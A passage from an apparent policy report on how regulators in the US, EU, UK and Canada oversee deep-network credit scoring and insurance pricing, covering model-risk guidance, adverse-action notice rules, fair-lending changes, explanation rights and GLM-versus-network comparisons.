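The new documentation section is only two sentences long. It mentions three benefits, which are mostly uses within the bank: continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and fixing problems with models. It no longer mentions an outsider who has to understand the model. Under other parts of the guidance, validators of conceptual soundness are still supposed to document the main modelling choices, the assumptions and the selection of data. For a network, this would cover a good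 part of what an auditor needs.

The best-known sentence in the new guidance, that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", changed the law less than it might seem. A footnote cites rules the agencies adopted in 2021, which already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for failing to follow guidance. The footnote also preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models. The larger practical change is that examiners can no longer point to a detailed official description of good practice when arguing that a bank's methods are unsound.

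### Which models are covered?

SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software that applies no such theory. The more natural reading is that a scorecard is a model, because its points come from a logistic regression. A bank that wanted to avoid validating a short scorecard might argue that it is excluded, because a clerk can apply it by adding up the points, which is simple arithmetic.

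The agencies apply the principles to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so deep networks that only make predictions are covered. They exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, as too new and fast-changing. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Another opinion piece, Stanley's (2026) *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, maintains that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks.

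The footnote that makes this exclusion does not define generative AI, and some credit models are borderline cases. Nubank's nuFormer first learned to predict the next code in a customer's transaction history, much as a language model learns to predict text, but its final output is a default probability. The guidance should probably cover a model of this kind built by an American bank, because the bank would use it to estimate a number rather than generate content. A language model that reads an application and writes a recommendation would more clearly be excluded.

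The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds the agency's only listed guidance devoted to credit scoring, a 1997 bulletin for examiners, along with its appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. The general guidance that replaced the bulletin does not discuss credit scoring separately. The OCC also withdrew the 2021 examiner booklet.

Even when a vendor withholds the details of its model, the agencies still expect the bank or an outside party to validate it. According to an older FDIC examination manual, a bank's policies might require the vendor to provide evidence of how it developed the model, test results, and documented assumptions and limitations. They might also require the bank to test the model on its own customers. These requirements help when a vendor keeps its model secret, but they do not make a network's form easier to interpret.

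### The August rule on supervisory criticism

The OCC and the FDIC went further on 27 August 2026 with a joint rule on when examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that directs a bank to correct a problem. In the accompanying bulletin, the OCC (2026) said it was critical to put material financial risks ahead of "concerns related to policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks".

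Under the rule, an examiner can issue this criticism if the bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and the departure has materially harmed its finances, or could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The other ground is an actual violation of banking law. The OCC (2026) has proposed separating substantive violations from technical ones so that it could handle the technical ones in other ways.

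Examiners can make a "supervisory observation" about weaknesses that fall short of this test. The bank does not have to act on the observation or show it to the board, and the examiner cannot demand a plan or track whether the bank responded.

Suppose a bank with $30 billion in assets cannot reconstruct how it trained its credit network, and the network wrongly refuses 500 good borrowers, each worth $400 in profit. The bank loses $200,000, less than a thousandth of 1% of its assets. The examiner could record the missing documentation as an observation, but would struggle to show material financial harm. If the bank also could not give applicants the reasons that the law requires, the examiner might be able to cite a violation. The same gap would be more serious if the network priced the bank's whole mortgage portfolio, because an error there could threaten the bank.

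The test therefore protects banks and the insurance fund better than it protects applicants. Approving too many bad loans eventually causes losses, but refusing good borrowers produces no defaults to count, because the bank never makes the loans.

### More questions from examiners

While the agencies narrowed the grounds for criticism, examiners were asking more about AI. By June, they had begun to raise it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

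Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published a playbook of questions, document lists and risk tiers. Like the federal texts, it offers tools that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Most American banks are far below the $30 billion at which the federal guidance becomes most relevant, so the playbook may matter more to them than SR 26-2 does.

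*Super Intelligence* (2026), which the OCC published on 4 November, is a framework for the agency's own examiners. Its title is the federal government's new term for AI. The framework covers sixteen areas of control, and the uses it lists include credit decisions. One of the areas is "Documentation & Auditability", which the OCC groups with testing, vendor risk and internal audit under the heading of assurance. This group is meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls keep working. It therefore covers auditability in the procedural sense, but not the explanation of individual scores.

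Some of the framework's suggestions would suit a credit network. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider explainability, among other factors, when it classifies a use of AI by risk. It may also monitor for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as for average performance. A validator would need that kind of monitoring to find a reversal that affects few borrowers. The framework also acknowledges that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law.

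But an OCC footnote describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI and refers readers to the April guidance for non-generative models. A network that only predicts default therefore falls mainly under the April guidance, the shorter of the two documents. The framework also creates no enforceable standards, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it.

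In April the agencies also promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI. The request would let banks, researchers and consumer groups comment before the agencies decide on further guidance. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published it.

### Europe, Britain and Canada

A large euro-area bank needs permission from the European Central Bank (ECB) to calculate its capital requirements with its own credit models. EU law requires these models' estimates to be plausible and intuitive. The bank must document each statistical model's theory, assumptions and mathematical basis, and the circumstances in which the model does not work well. The models' ratings must also play an essential part in the bank's lending decisions, which makes it harder to show the supervisor a readable model while using an unrelated deep network to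 decide on loans.

The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It accepts such models if the bank can explain them adequately and show that their performance justifies their complexity. In the 2026 benchmark of credit models, TabPFN-3's lead of 0.050 over logistic regression might justify the added complexity. A bank already using CatBoost would find it harder to justify T2G-Former, which ranked borrowers no better.

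Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its model-risk principles, SS1/23, since May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, and they cover all of those banks' models. Each bank has to make a senior manager responsible for its overall model-risk framework and sort its models into tiers by importance and complexity. The bank may consider how interpretable a model is when judging its complexity.

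The British documentation standard is at least as demanding as the American one of 2011. Under it, an independent expert should be able to understand how the model works, identify its main assumptions and limitations, and replicate the parameter estimates and results. An expert who has the data and specification for a logistic regression will get the same coefficients. Replicating a network also requires the random seed, the order of the training data and the software versions. If the bank keeps these records, the expert can come close, but may still get slightly different weights on another processor.

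Canada's federal regulator of financial institutions issued its final guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and unlike the American guidance, E-23 does not exclude generative AI. In July 2026, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) said that institutions had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The evidence E-23 requires varies with a model's risk.

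The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply to credit scoring of individuals, even if the lender doesn't use the model to calculate capital. Before the system goes into use, the provider, who develops it or has it developed, must prepare technical documentation that describes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, where the training data came from, and the test results. The system must log events automatically, and the user must keep the logs for at least six months. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output and override it. Banks can build much of this into the records and governance that financial law already requires.

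Under the EU AI Act, providers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee an independent audit before use. But authorities can demand the documentation, and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Inadequate documentation can therefore be an offence even without evidence that it endangered a bank.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, European lenders have to rely on existing financial and data protection law. It remains unclear whether a plain logistic regression counts as AI, so a lender that replaces one with a network may take on duties it did not have before.

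### Proportionate or too lenient?

Supporters of the American change say it corrects guidance that had become a burden. The OCC (2026) presented the April text as part of its effort to tailor supervision to each bank and reduce unnecessary work. According to Orrick, banks had invested heavily in fixed validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, and there was evidence that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. A small bank with one purchased scorecard has little need for a validation department designed for a large trading bank.

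Under the new approach, complexity still raises a model's inherent risk, and models with more influence on a bank's business still warrant closer oversight. A network that decides on most of a large bank's loans should therefore get more scrutiny than a scorecard used for a small product. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools for checking banks' AI even without new rules.

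Critics have concentrated on the limits to examiners' powers. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have also pressed Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies. Both complaints concern cyberattacks and AI agents more than credit models, but the same restrictions apply when an examiner finds a poorly documented deep network.

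Supervisors have the strongest reason to be flexible when they assess conceptual soundness. If they required a theoretical basis that no network can provide, they would either keep out useful models or encourage banks to write a theoretical justification after the fact. Validators would use their time better by comparing the network with a scorecard, borrower by borrower.

The same argument does not support the weaker documentation standard. Someone reviewing a network depends more on the records kept about it, because its weights do not explain the model as a scorecard's points table partly does. The British principles suggest that supervisors can review less important models in less depth and still ask for records that would let an outside expert replicate them.

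Banks have a commercial reason to test their predictions, since bad loans cost them money. They have less reason to preserve the training data, code and random seed for someone who might later dispute a loan refusal. Saving these takes little effort when the bank builds the model, but otherwise they may be impossible to reconstruct once the staff have left and the data have changed.

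## Can a refused borrower still learn and contest the reasons?

A refused applicant never sees the bank's validation file, but in the United States the applicant gets an adverse-action notice, which must state the specific reasons for the refusal. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to fight discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the Act.

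A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can give the reasons at once or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. It can't simply write that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires its own notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the two laws serve different purposes. The FCRA notice names the credit bureau that supplied information and, if the lender used a credit score, the key factors that lowered it. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy the ECOA.

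### Reasons from a scorecard

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rule, describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scorecard. In both, the lender measures how far the applicant's points for each factor fall below an average. That average can cover either all applicants or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

Take the applicant from the worked example. If the lender refuses everyone with a default probability above 50%, this applicant is 20 points short. With invented averages, the two methods give these results:

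| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Points short | Average of all applicants | Points short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 80% | 65% | 9 | 40% | 23 |
| Years of history | 4 | 7.5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 |

The applicant's main problem is a short history when compared with people who barely passed, but it is utilisation, by a wide margin, when compared with everyone. The regulation allows either answer. It sets no fixed number of reasons, although the official interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help, so this lender could list all three factors. A lender with a twelve-factor scorecard would have to leave most of them out to follow that advice, and its choice of average can determine which ones the applicant is told about.

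The notice also leaves out much that the lender knows, so even with the most readable model, the applicant sees only a few words. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The ECOA notice doesn't have to include the points, the pass mark or the value the lender had on file either.

### Reasons from a network

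A network does not assign separate points to credit utilisation, because the effect of utilisation depends on the other inputs. The lender must therefore first construct a substitute for a points shortfall. It might calculate Shapley values, using borrowers just above the approval line as the reference group, and then describe the largest contributions in words.

The official interpretation allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two scorecard methods. An explainable boosting machine easily meets this standard because each input has its own curve and therefore its own number of points. A network has no factor scores to compare the results with, so both the lender and an examiner would struggle to prove whether the lender's method is similar enough.

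A careful lender would also check each reason by changing the input in small steps and watching the score. For the applicant with two missed payments, the small network's Shapley values ranked missed payments first, although removing one missed payment would raise the predicted risk. A notice that listed "missed payments" might still comply, because the reason has to accurately describe a factor the model used, and the network did use missed payments. The lender does not have to say whether missed payments raised or lowered the predicted risk.

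There is some evidence that lenders can find the right factors in more ordinary cases. The American research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models, and published the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Some tools reliably picked out features that drove refusals, even for complex models, but no tool did best on every test. A lender therefore has to test a tool on its own model before relying on it for notices.

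A lender owes the applicant the reasons even if another company built the model. The American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* advises lenders to include a right to vet such models in their contracts. Without that right, a lender might have to give applicants reasons it can't check.

### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. The bureau held that these lenders still had to give specific reasons, and so could not lawfully refuse people using a model whose refusals they could not explain.

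In a second circular, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the following April, the CFPB (2024) addressed lenders that choose the closest reason on the official sample form. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit line because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods bought.

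An American lender using a transformer like Nubank's would struggle to meet that standard, because it would have to trace a refusal from the transformer's unnamed numbers back to particular kinds of payment.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group that also publishes legal manuals, points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the official interpretations. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where this would reduce the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. It did not criticise what any particular document said.

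Most of what the circulars required is based on text that still binds lenders. Under the Act, a statement of reasons is valid only if it contains the specific reasons. According to an appendix to Regulation B, a lender does not comply by checking the closest factor on the form if it used a different one. The official interpretation requires the lender to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. None of these texts makes an exception for complex models. The circulars' examples about professions and shopping have no such backing, so a court can decide whether they are persuasive.

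The larger loss is in enforcement. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still act, and applicants can sue, with punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. However, an applicant who gets a plausible reason cannot tell whether it is false. An examiner who can query the model could find out, but the CFPB now plans to do less of this.

### Less reason to look for discrimination

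On 22 April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B but did not change its notice rule. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", also called disparate-impact liability. Under this test, a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if one of its practices disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the practice if it served a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

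According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The change took effect on 21 July. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people.

The change from an effects test to a test of intention matters most for opaque models. If a scorecard contains a proxy for race, the proxy has a row in the points table, and a reviewer can ask who put it there and why. A network can build a proxy from addresses and shopping habits without anyone at the lender intending it or knowing about it. The effects test covered that case because it was based on results, but a test of intention mostly does not cover it.

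The effects test also gave lenders a reason to take advantage of predictive multiplicity. Suppose two networks rank borrowers equally well and each approve 58% of men, but one approves 48% of women and the other 55%. A lender that feared an effects claim had good reason to look for the second network and use it. Under the amended regulation, a lender that uses the first network without looking for the second is safe from such a claim under the ECOA, at least as the CFPB now reads the Act.

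The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes the incentive argument at length. Its plaintiffs include two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that lenders pay to test credit models for discrimination. They allege that the rule removes the main reason to hire them, and that BLDS's clients have already cut their spending. Both companies have a financial interest in the case, but if they can prove the lost business, it would be direct evidence that lenders are testing less.

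Lenders may also worry about testing voluntarily. The complaint cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as signs that lenders fear the CFPB would treat efforts to reduce disparities as unlawful discrimination.

The CFPB argues that the Act bans only intentional discrimination. It also says that liability for discriminatory effects may discourage lenders from adopting policies that would expand access to credit, and could push them to balance their results by race, which would raise constitutional problems. According to the complaint, the bureau gave no examples of either outcome and conceded that some consumers may be refused credit or pay more because of policies with unjustified effects.

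Lenders still have some incentive to test their models. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Fair Housing Act and state fair-lending laws may still impose disparate-impact liability. Mortgage lenders therefore have a strong reason to test. For credit cards and car loans, the incentive depends on the state, and the NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong statutes. A national lender that uses one model everywhere may well keep testing it to comply with those statutes.

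Outsiders will have less data to run the tests themselves. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped the reasons for refusals from the data lenders must report on small-business loans, according to its *Regulations and policy*.

### The lawsuits against the rule

The rule was still in force in early December 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Washington on 27 May, but did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, Judge Beryl Howell scheduled written arguments through 12 January 2027. A decision before then is unlikely.

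The plaintiffs must first show that they are entitled to sue. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the most common obstacle for organisations is proving injury, which requires them to show that a rule directly interferes with their core activities. This helps explain why the complaint describes the lost testing work in such detail. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations, represented by the NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund, filed a second suit in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced it for the NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

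The main dispute is over the wording of the ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The plaintiffs note that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established the effects test. Consumer Finance Monitor says that the Act lacks the language that typically supports liability based on effects, and that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well reject it. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the CFPB's change of position doesn't settle the question.

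### The European route

European law gives applicants rights over their data and over automated decisions, whatever model the lender uses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can make them if they are necessary for a contract or if the applicant explicitly consents, but the applicant can then demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Legislation can also authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for these decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

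Lenders often buy scores from a credit bureau, so it was unclear whether the lender or the bureau had made the decision. In a case against SCHUFA, a woman whose loan application had failed asked the bureau how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

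In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise the bureau would owe the borrower no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how the score was calculated. The ruling depends on how the lender uses the score, so it covers a logistic regression as well as a deep network.

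In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, which the Court decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

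A bureau could not meet this standard by publishing all 4,481 weights of the larger example network, and even the lender's four-number formula would need some explanation. A counterfactual explanation might pass, and a lender can compute one for any type of model, so on its face the judgment does not favour scorecards. The requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" may be harder to meet with a network, because a simplified formula fitted near the applicant, as in LIME, describes a different procedure from the one that produced the score.

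Dun & Bradstreet also claimed trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. A judge can read a secret scorecard and see which rows matter to the case, but would need an expert to say what, if anything, can be learned from a network's weights.

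Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The lender must provide the explanation even when a person made the decision with the system's help, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR often does not cover. But a lender might comply by saying that the score was decisive and that utilisation was the main factor, without explaining how the system produced the score. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the EU postponed to December 2027, so it is unclear whether the delay affects it.

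Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 provides one for most consumer credit other than mortgages. Under national rules due to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a human review.

### Finding a wrong entry

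An applicant's simplest challenge is to show that the lender's information is wrong. Such errors are common enough to matter. In a Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 consumers, reported to Congress in 2012, about one in five had an error corrected on at least one of their three credit reports, and about one in twenty had a score that changed by more than 25 points.

A refused American applicant can get a free copy of the credit report the lender used and dispute any entry in it. This works equally well whether the lender used a scorecard or a network. Errors in information from other sources are harder to spot, because the ECOA notice names a factor without giving its value. An applicant who reads "number of missed payments" can't tell whether the lender has one on file or three. The European right to a copy of one's data is more useful for finding such errors because it covers the values.

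A borrower has far more entries to check when a model uses years of raw transactions, but that is due to the richer data rather than the network. The network itself makes it harder to tell which errors are worth correcting. In the lender's scorecard, a wrongly recorded missed payment always lowers the score by 14 points. In a network, the effect of the same error varies from file to file, and only someone who can run the model can find out how large it is.

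### Disputing the rule

An applicant may accept that the data are correct but object to how the model uses them. A recent immigrant, for example, might argue that four years of credit history is too little to judge someone who paid debts abroad for twenty years.

American law gives little help to a refused applicant who wants to dispute a factor's weight, whatever model the lender uses. The lender doesn't have to explain how the factor counted, so the applicant doesn't learn what that weight was. Replacing a secret scorecard with a network therefore takes little away from the applicant at this stage.

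Those who can force the lender to open its files, such as a court, a regulator or a consumer group's expert witness, lose more. They could read in the scorecard that each year of history adds about three points, and ask for the evidence. With a network, they have to run experiments to find out how much a year adds, and the amount may differ for every borrower.

Human review has a similar problem. With a scorecard, a loan officer reviewing the immigrant's case can add back the points lost for a short credit history and see whether the total passes. With a network, the officer could enter twenty years of history instead of four, but would need to trust the model's response to a file that may be unlike any in its training data. The officer could also ignore the score and reassess the application, which gives this applicant a real remedy but does not correct the model for the next one.

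### Finding out what would change the result

The small network and the lender's formula both give the applicant in the worked example a default probability of 66.8%, and a notice could list utilisation as a reason under either model. To reach the 50% cut-off, the applicant would have to reduce utilisation from 80% to 45% under the formula, but to 10% under the network. If they guessed from the notice that paying off half the balance would be enough, they would still miss the cut-off under the network. A lender can calculate the target for either model, but American notices don't have to include it.

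For linear models, the lender can also find out whether an applicant could realistically get approved. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) uses integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to list the changes that would reverse a decision, leaving out things a person can't change. It can also prove that no such change exists, so an auditor can count the people a model would refuse whatever they did. A network made of units like those in the example is linear within each region, so a similar search is possible in principle, but the search quickly becomes harder as the number of regions grows.

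Knowing the target isn't always enough, even with a scorecard. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that such advice assumes that changing one input corresponds to something a person can do in the real world. Suppose a notice lists "number of credit cards" as a reason for refusal, and the applicant has two cards with limits of $5,000 each, owing $4,000 on one and nothing on the other. Closing the unused card would reduce the number of cards but raise utilisation from 40% to 80%.

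Ignoring such connections can also make the advice too demanding. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that counts both salary and savings. If savings stayed the same, an applicant would need a rise from $75,000 to $100,000. If part of any rise goes into savings, $85,000 would be enough. The bank's formula doesn't show how salary affects savings, so even a bank with a readable model needs separate knowledge of its customers' finances.

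Advice also goes out of date if the lender retrains its model while the applicant is still paying down a debt. The lender can keep the version that refused the applicant, run the new application through it as well, and honour the original advice for a stated period. This is as easy with a network as with a scorecard, but no American or European rule described here requires it.

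## What do insurance regulators lose when a pricing model is no longer a GLM?

Most American states require car and home insurers to file their rates, so state regulators can often examine a pricing formula before insurers use it. Some states must approve the rates in advance, while others let insurers use them immediately and review them later. The law usually requires that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Unfair discrimination mainly means charging different prices to customers with the same expected costs. Reviewers have built much of their method around the generalized linear model (GLM), because it produces a list of factors they can check one at a time.

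### A premium as a product of factors

Insurers usually model how often a customer will claim (frequency) separately from how much a claim will cost (severity). A typical frequency GLM sets the logarithm of the expected number of claims equal to a weighted sum of the inputs. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so each coefficient becomes a multiplier. For example, a coefficient of 0.588 for drivers under 25 multiplies their expected number of claims by e^0.588, or 1.80.

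Suppose the reference customer is a 40-year-old with a family car in a small town, who is expected to make 0.05 claims a year at an average cost of $6,000. The base rate is then $300. In an invented tariff, a 22-year-old with a sports car in a city gets these factors:

| Characteristic | Frequency factor | Severity factor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| City | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
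| Sports car | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| All three | 2.57 | 1.24 | 3.19 |

The model predicts 0.129 claims a year at $7,425 each, an expected cost of $956. The insurer adds its expenses and profit to get the price. Anyone with the table can repeat the calculation, and can also see that city drivers claim more often but for smaller amounts.

A GLM for claim counts also helps a reviewer because, if the insurer fits it in the standard way, its predictions for each category add up to the claims that category had in the training data. If city drivers made 2,200 claims, their predictions total 2,200. A network's predictions are not guaranteed to match these totals, partly because developers usually stop its training early to keep it from memorising the data.

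### Reviewing a filing factor by factor

The reviewer of this tariff might start with the factor of 1.80 for young drivers. If its coefficient has a standard error of 0.05, the factor plausibly lies between about 1.63 and 1.99. An insurer that files 2.20 instead is charging young drivers more than its own model supports, and the reviewer can ask why.

States that lack the staff for this can refer a model to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body. Its review team helps for free but leaves the decision to the state, according to NAIC's *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*, a staff presentation. The state must first sign an agreement that guarantees confidentiality, and other states that have signed can read the team's reports. The team's manual includes a white paper on predictive models and a checklist for GLMs. Reviewers who follow this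 approach ask for evidence of several kinds, and a network can supply only some of it:

| What the reviewer asks for | GLM | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Source and quality of each input | Available | Available |
| Accuracy on data not used for fitting | Available | Available |
| Effect of the new rates on current customers | Available | Available |
| A reason why each input should raise or lower costs | Reviewer compares it with the factor | No single factor to compare it with |
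| Size and statistical significance of each factor | Coefficient, standard error and p-value | No counterpart |
| Difference between modelled and filed factors | One subtraction per factor | No counterpart unless the insurer converts the network into a table |

The missing items all depend on a factor having one value. In a network, being under 25 might multiply expected claims by 1.6 for a driver with a small car in a village and by 2.3 for a driver with a sports car in a city. That difference could be real, and a GLM can include it too, but the actuary has to add the interaction deliberately and file it as a two-way table.

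How much a regulator loses depends on the number of inputs. With four inputs of five categories each, an insurer could print all 625 expected costs a network can produce, and the regulator could inspect every one. With ten such inputs, the network could produce 9,765,625 expected costs, whereas a GLM without interactions would need only 41 coefficients to determine all of its expected costs.

Some laws rely on pricing factors having measurable weights. California requires car insurers to give the most weight to a driver's safety record, then annual mileage, then years of driving experience, and less to everything else. An insurer using a GLM can calculate these weights from the model's factor tables and the insurer's mix of customers. With a neural network, it would need a measure of importance such as Shapley values, and another measure might rank the factors differently.

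### Do networks predict claims better?

The AUC is of limited use for pricing, because an insurer needs the right amount as well as the right ranking. Actuaries often compare frequency models by their Poisson deviance, named after the standard probability distribution for counts:

deviance = (2/n) × Σ [ y × ln(y/ŷ) − (y − ŷ) ]

Here n is the number of customers, y is the number of claims a customer made and ŷ is the number the model predicted. The first term counts as zero for a customer with no claims. If a customer was insured for only part of the year, the prediction shrinks in proportion. Lower deviance is better.

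For the 22-year-old, a prediction of 0.129 adds 0.26 to the sum if there is no claim and 2.36 if there is one. A model that ignored the risk factors and predicted 0.05 would add 0.10 without a claim and 4.09 with one. Over 1,000 such drivers, 129 of whom claim once, the average deviance is 0.53 for the better model and 0.61 for the worse one. Even the right prediction leaves a deviance of 0.53 because nobody can tell which of these drivers will crash, so differences between good models look small.

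Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2025), in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, compared GLMs, boosted trees and several kinds of network on four sets of motor liability policies. The GLM was a strong opponent. They first fitted smooth curves to find useful effects and interactions, then used a regression tree to choose the bins. The plain networks had one to four hidden layers. Each network was trained three times from different random weights, and the researchers averaged the results. For claim frequency, the plain network compared with the GLM as follows:

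| Data | Policy records | Inputs | Plain network against the GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 67,856 | 5 | No significant difference |
| Belgium | 163,212 | 10 | No significant difference |
| France | 668,897 | 9 | Order depended on the scoring rule |
| Norway | 183,999 | 4 | Network worse |

The plain network was also worse calibrated than both the GLM and the boosted trees on every data set except the Belgian one. An insurer that replaced a carefully built GLM with this kind of network would have lost the factor table and gained little or nothing.

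Claim costs were harder to predict, and there were far fewer records to learn from. For example, only 4,624 of the Australian records had a claim. No model had the lowest error on all four data sets, and on the Australian and Norwegian data all the models performed about equally well.

One technique that helped the plain networks also makes them harder to interpret. A GLM has a separate factor for each make of car or region. Holvoet and colleagues trained a small network to compress all of a customer's categories into 5, 10 or 15 numbers, from which the network could reconstruct the categories. These numbers are unlabeled, so a reviewer can no longer look up the factor for a particular make.

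### A network on top of an existing model

The best results came from combined actuarial neural networks, which start with the prediction of a finished model and train a network to correct it. The existing prediction bypasses the hidden layers and goes straight to the output:

prediction = exp( a × network output + b × ln(existing prediction) + c )

In the fixed version, a and b are 1 and c is 0, so the model multiplies the existing prediction by e^(network output). If the network's output for the 22-year-old is 0.15, the multiplier is 1.16 and the expected cost rises from $956 to $1,110. A reviewer would see the familiar factors followed by an unexplained one.

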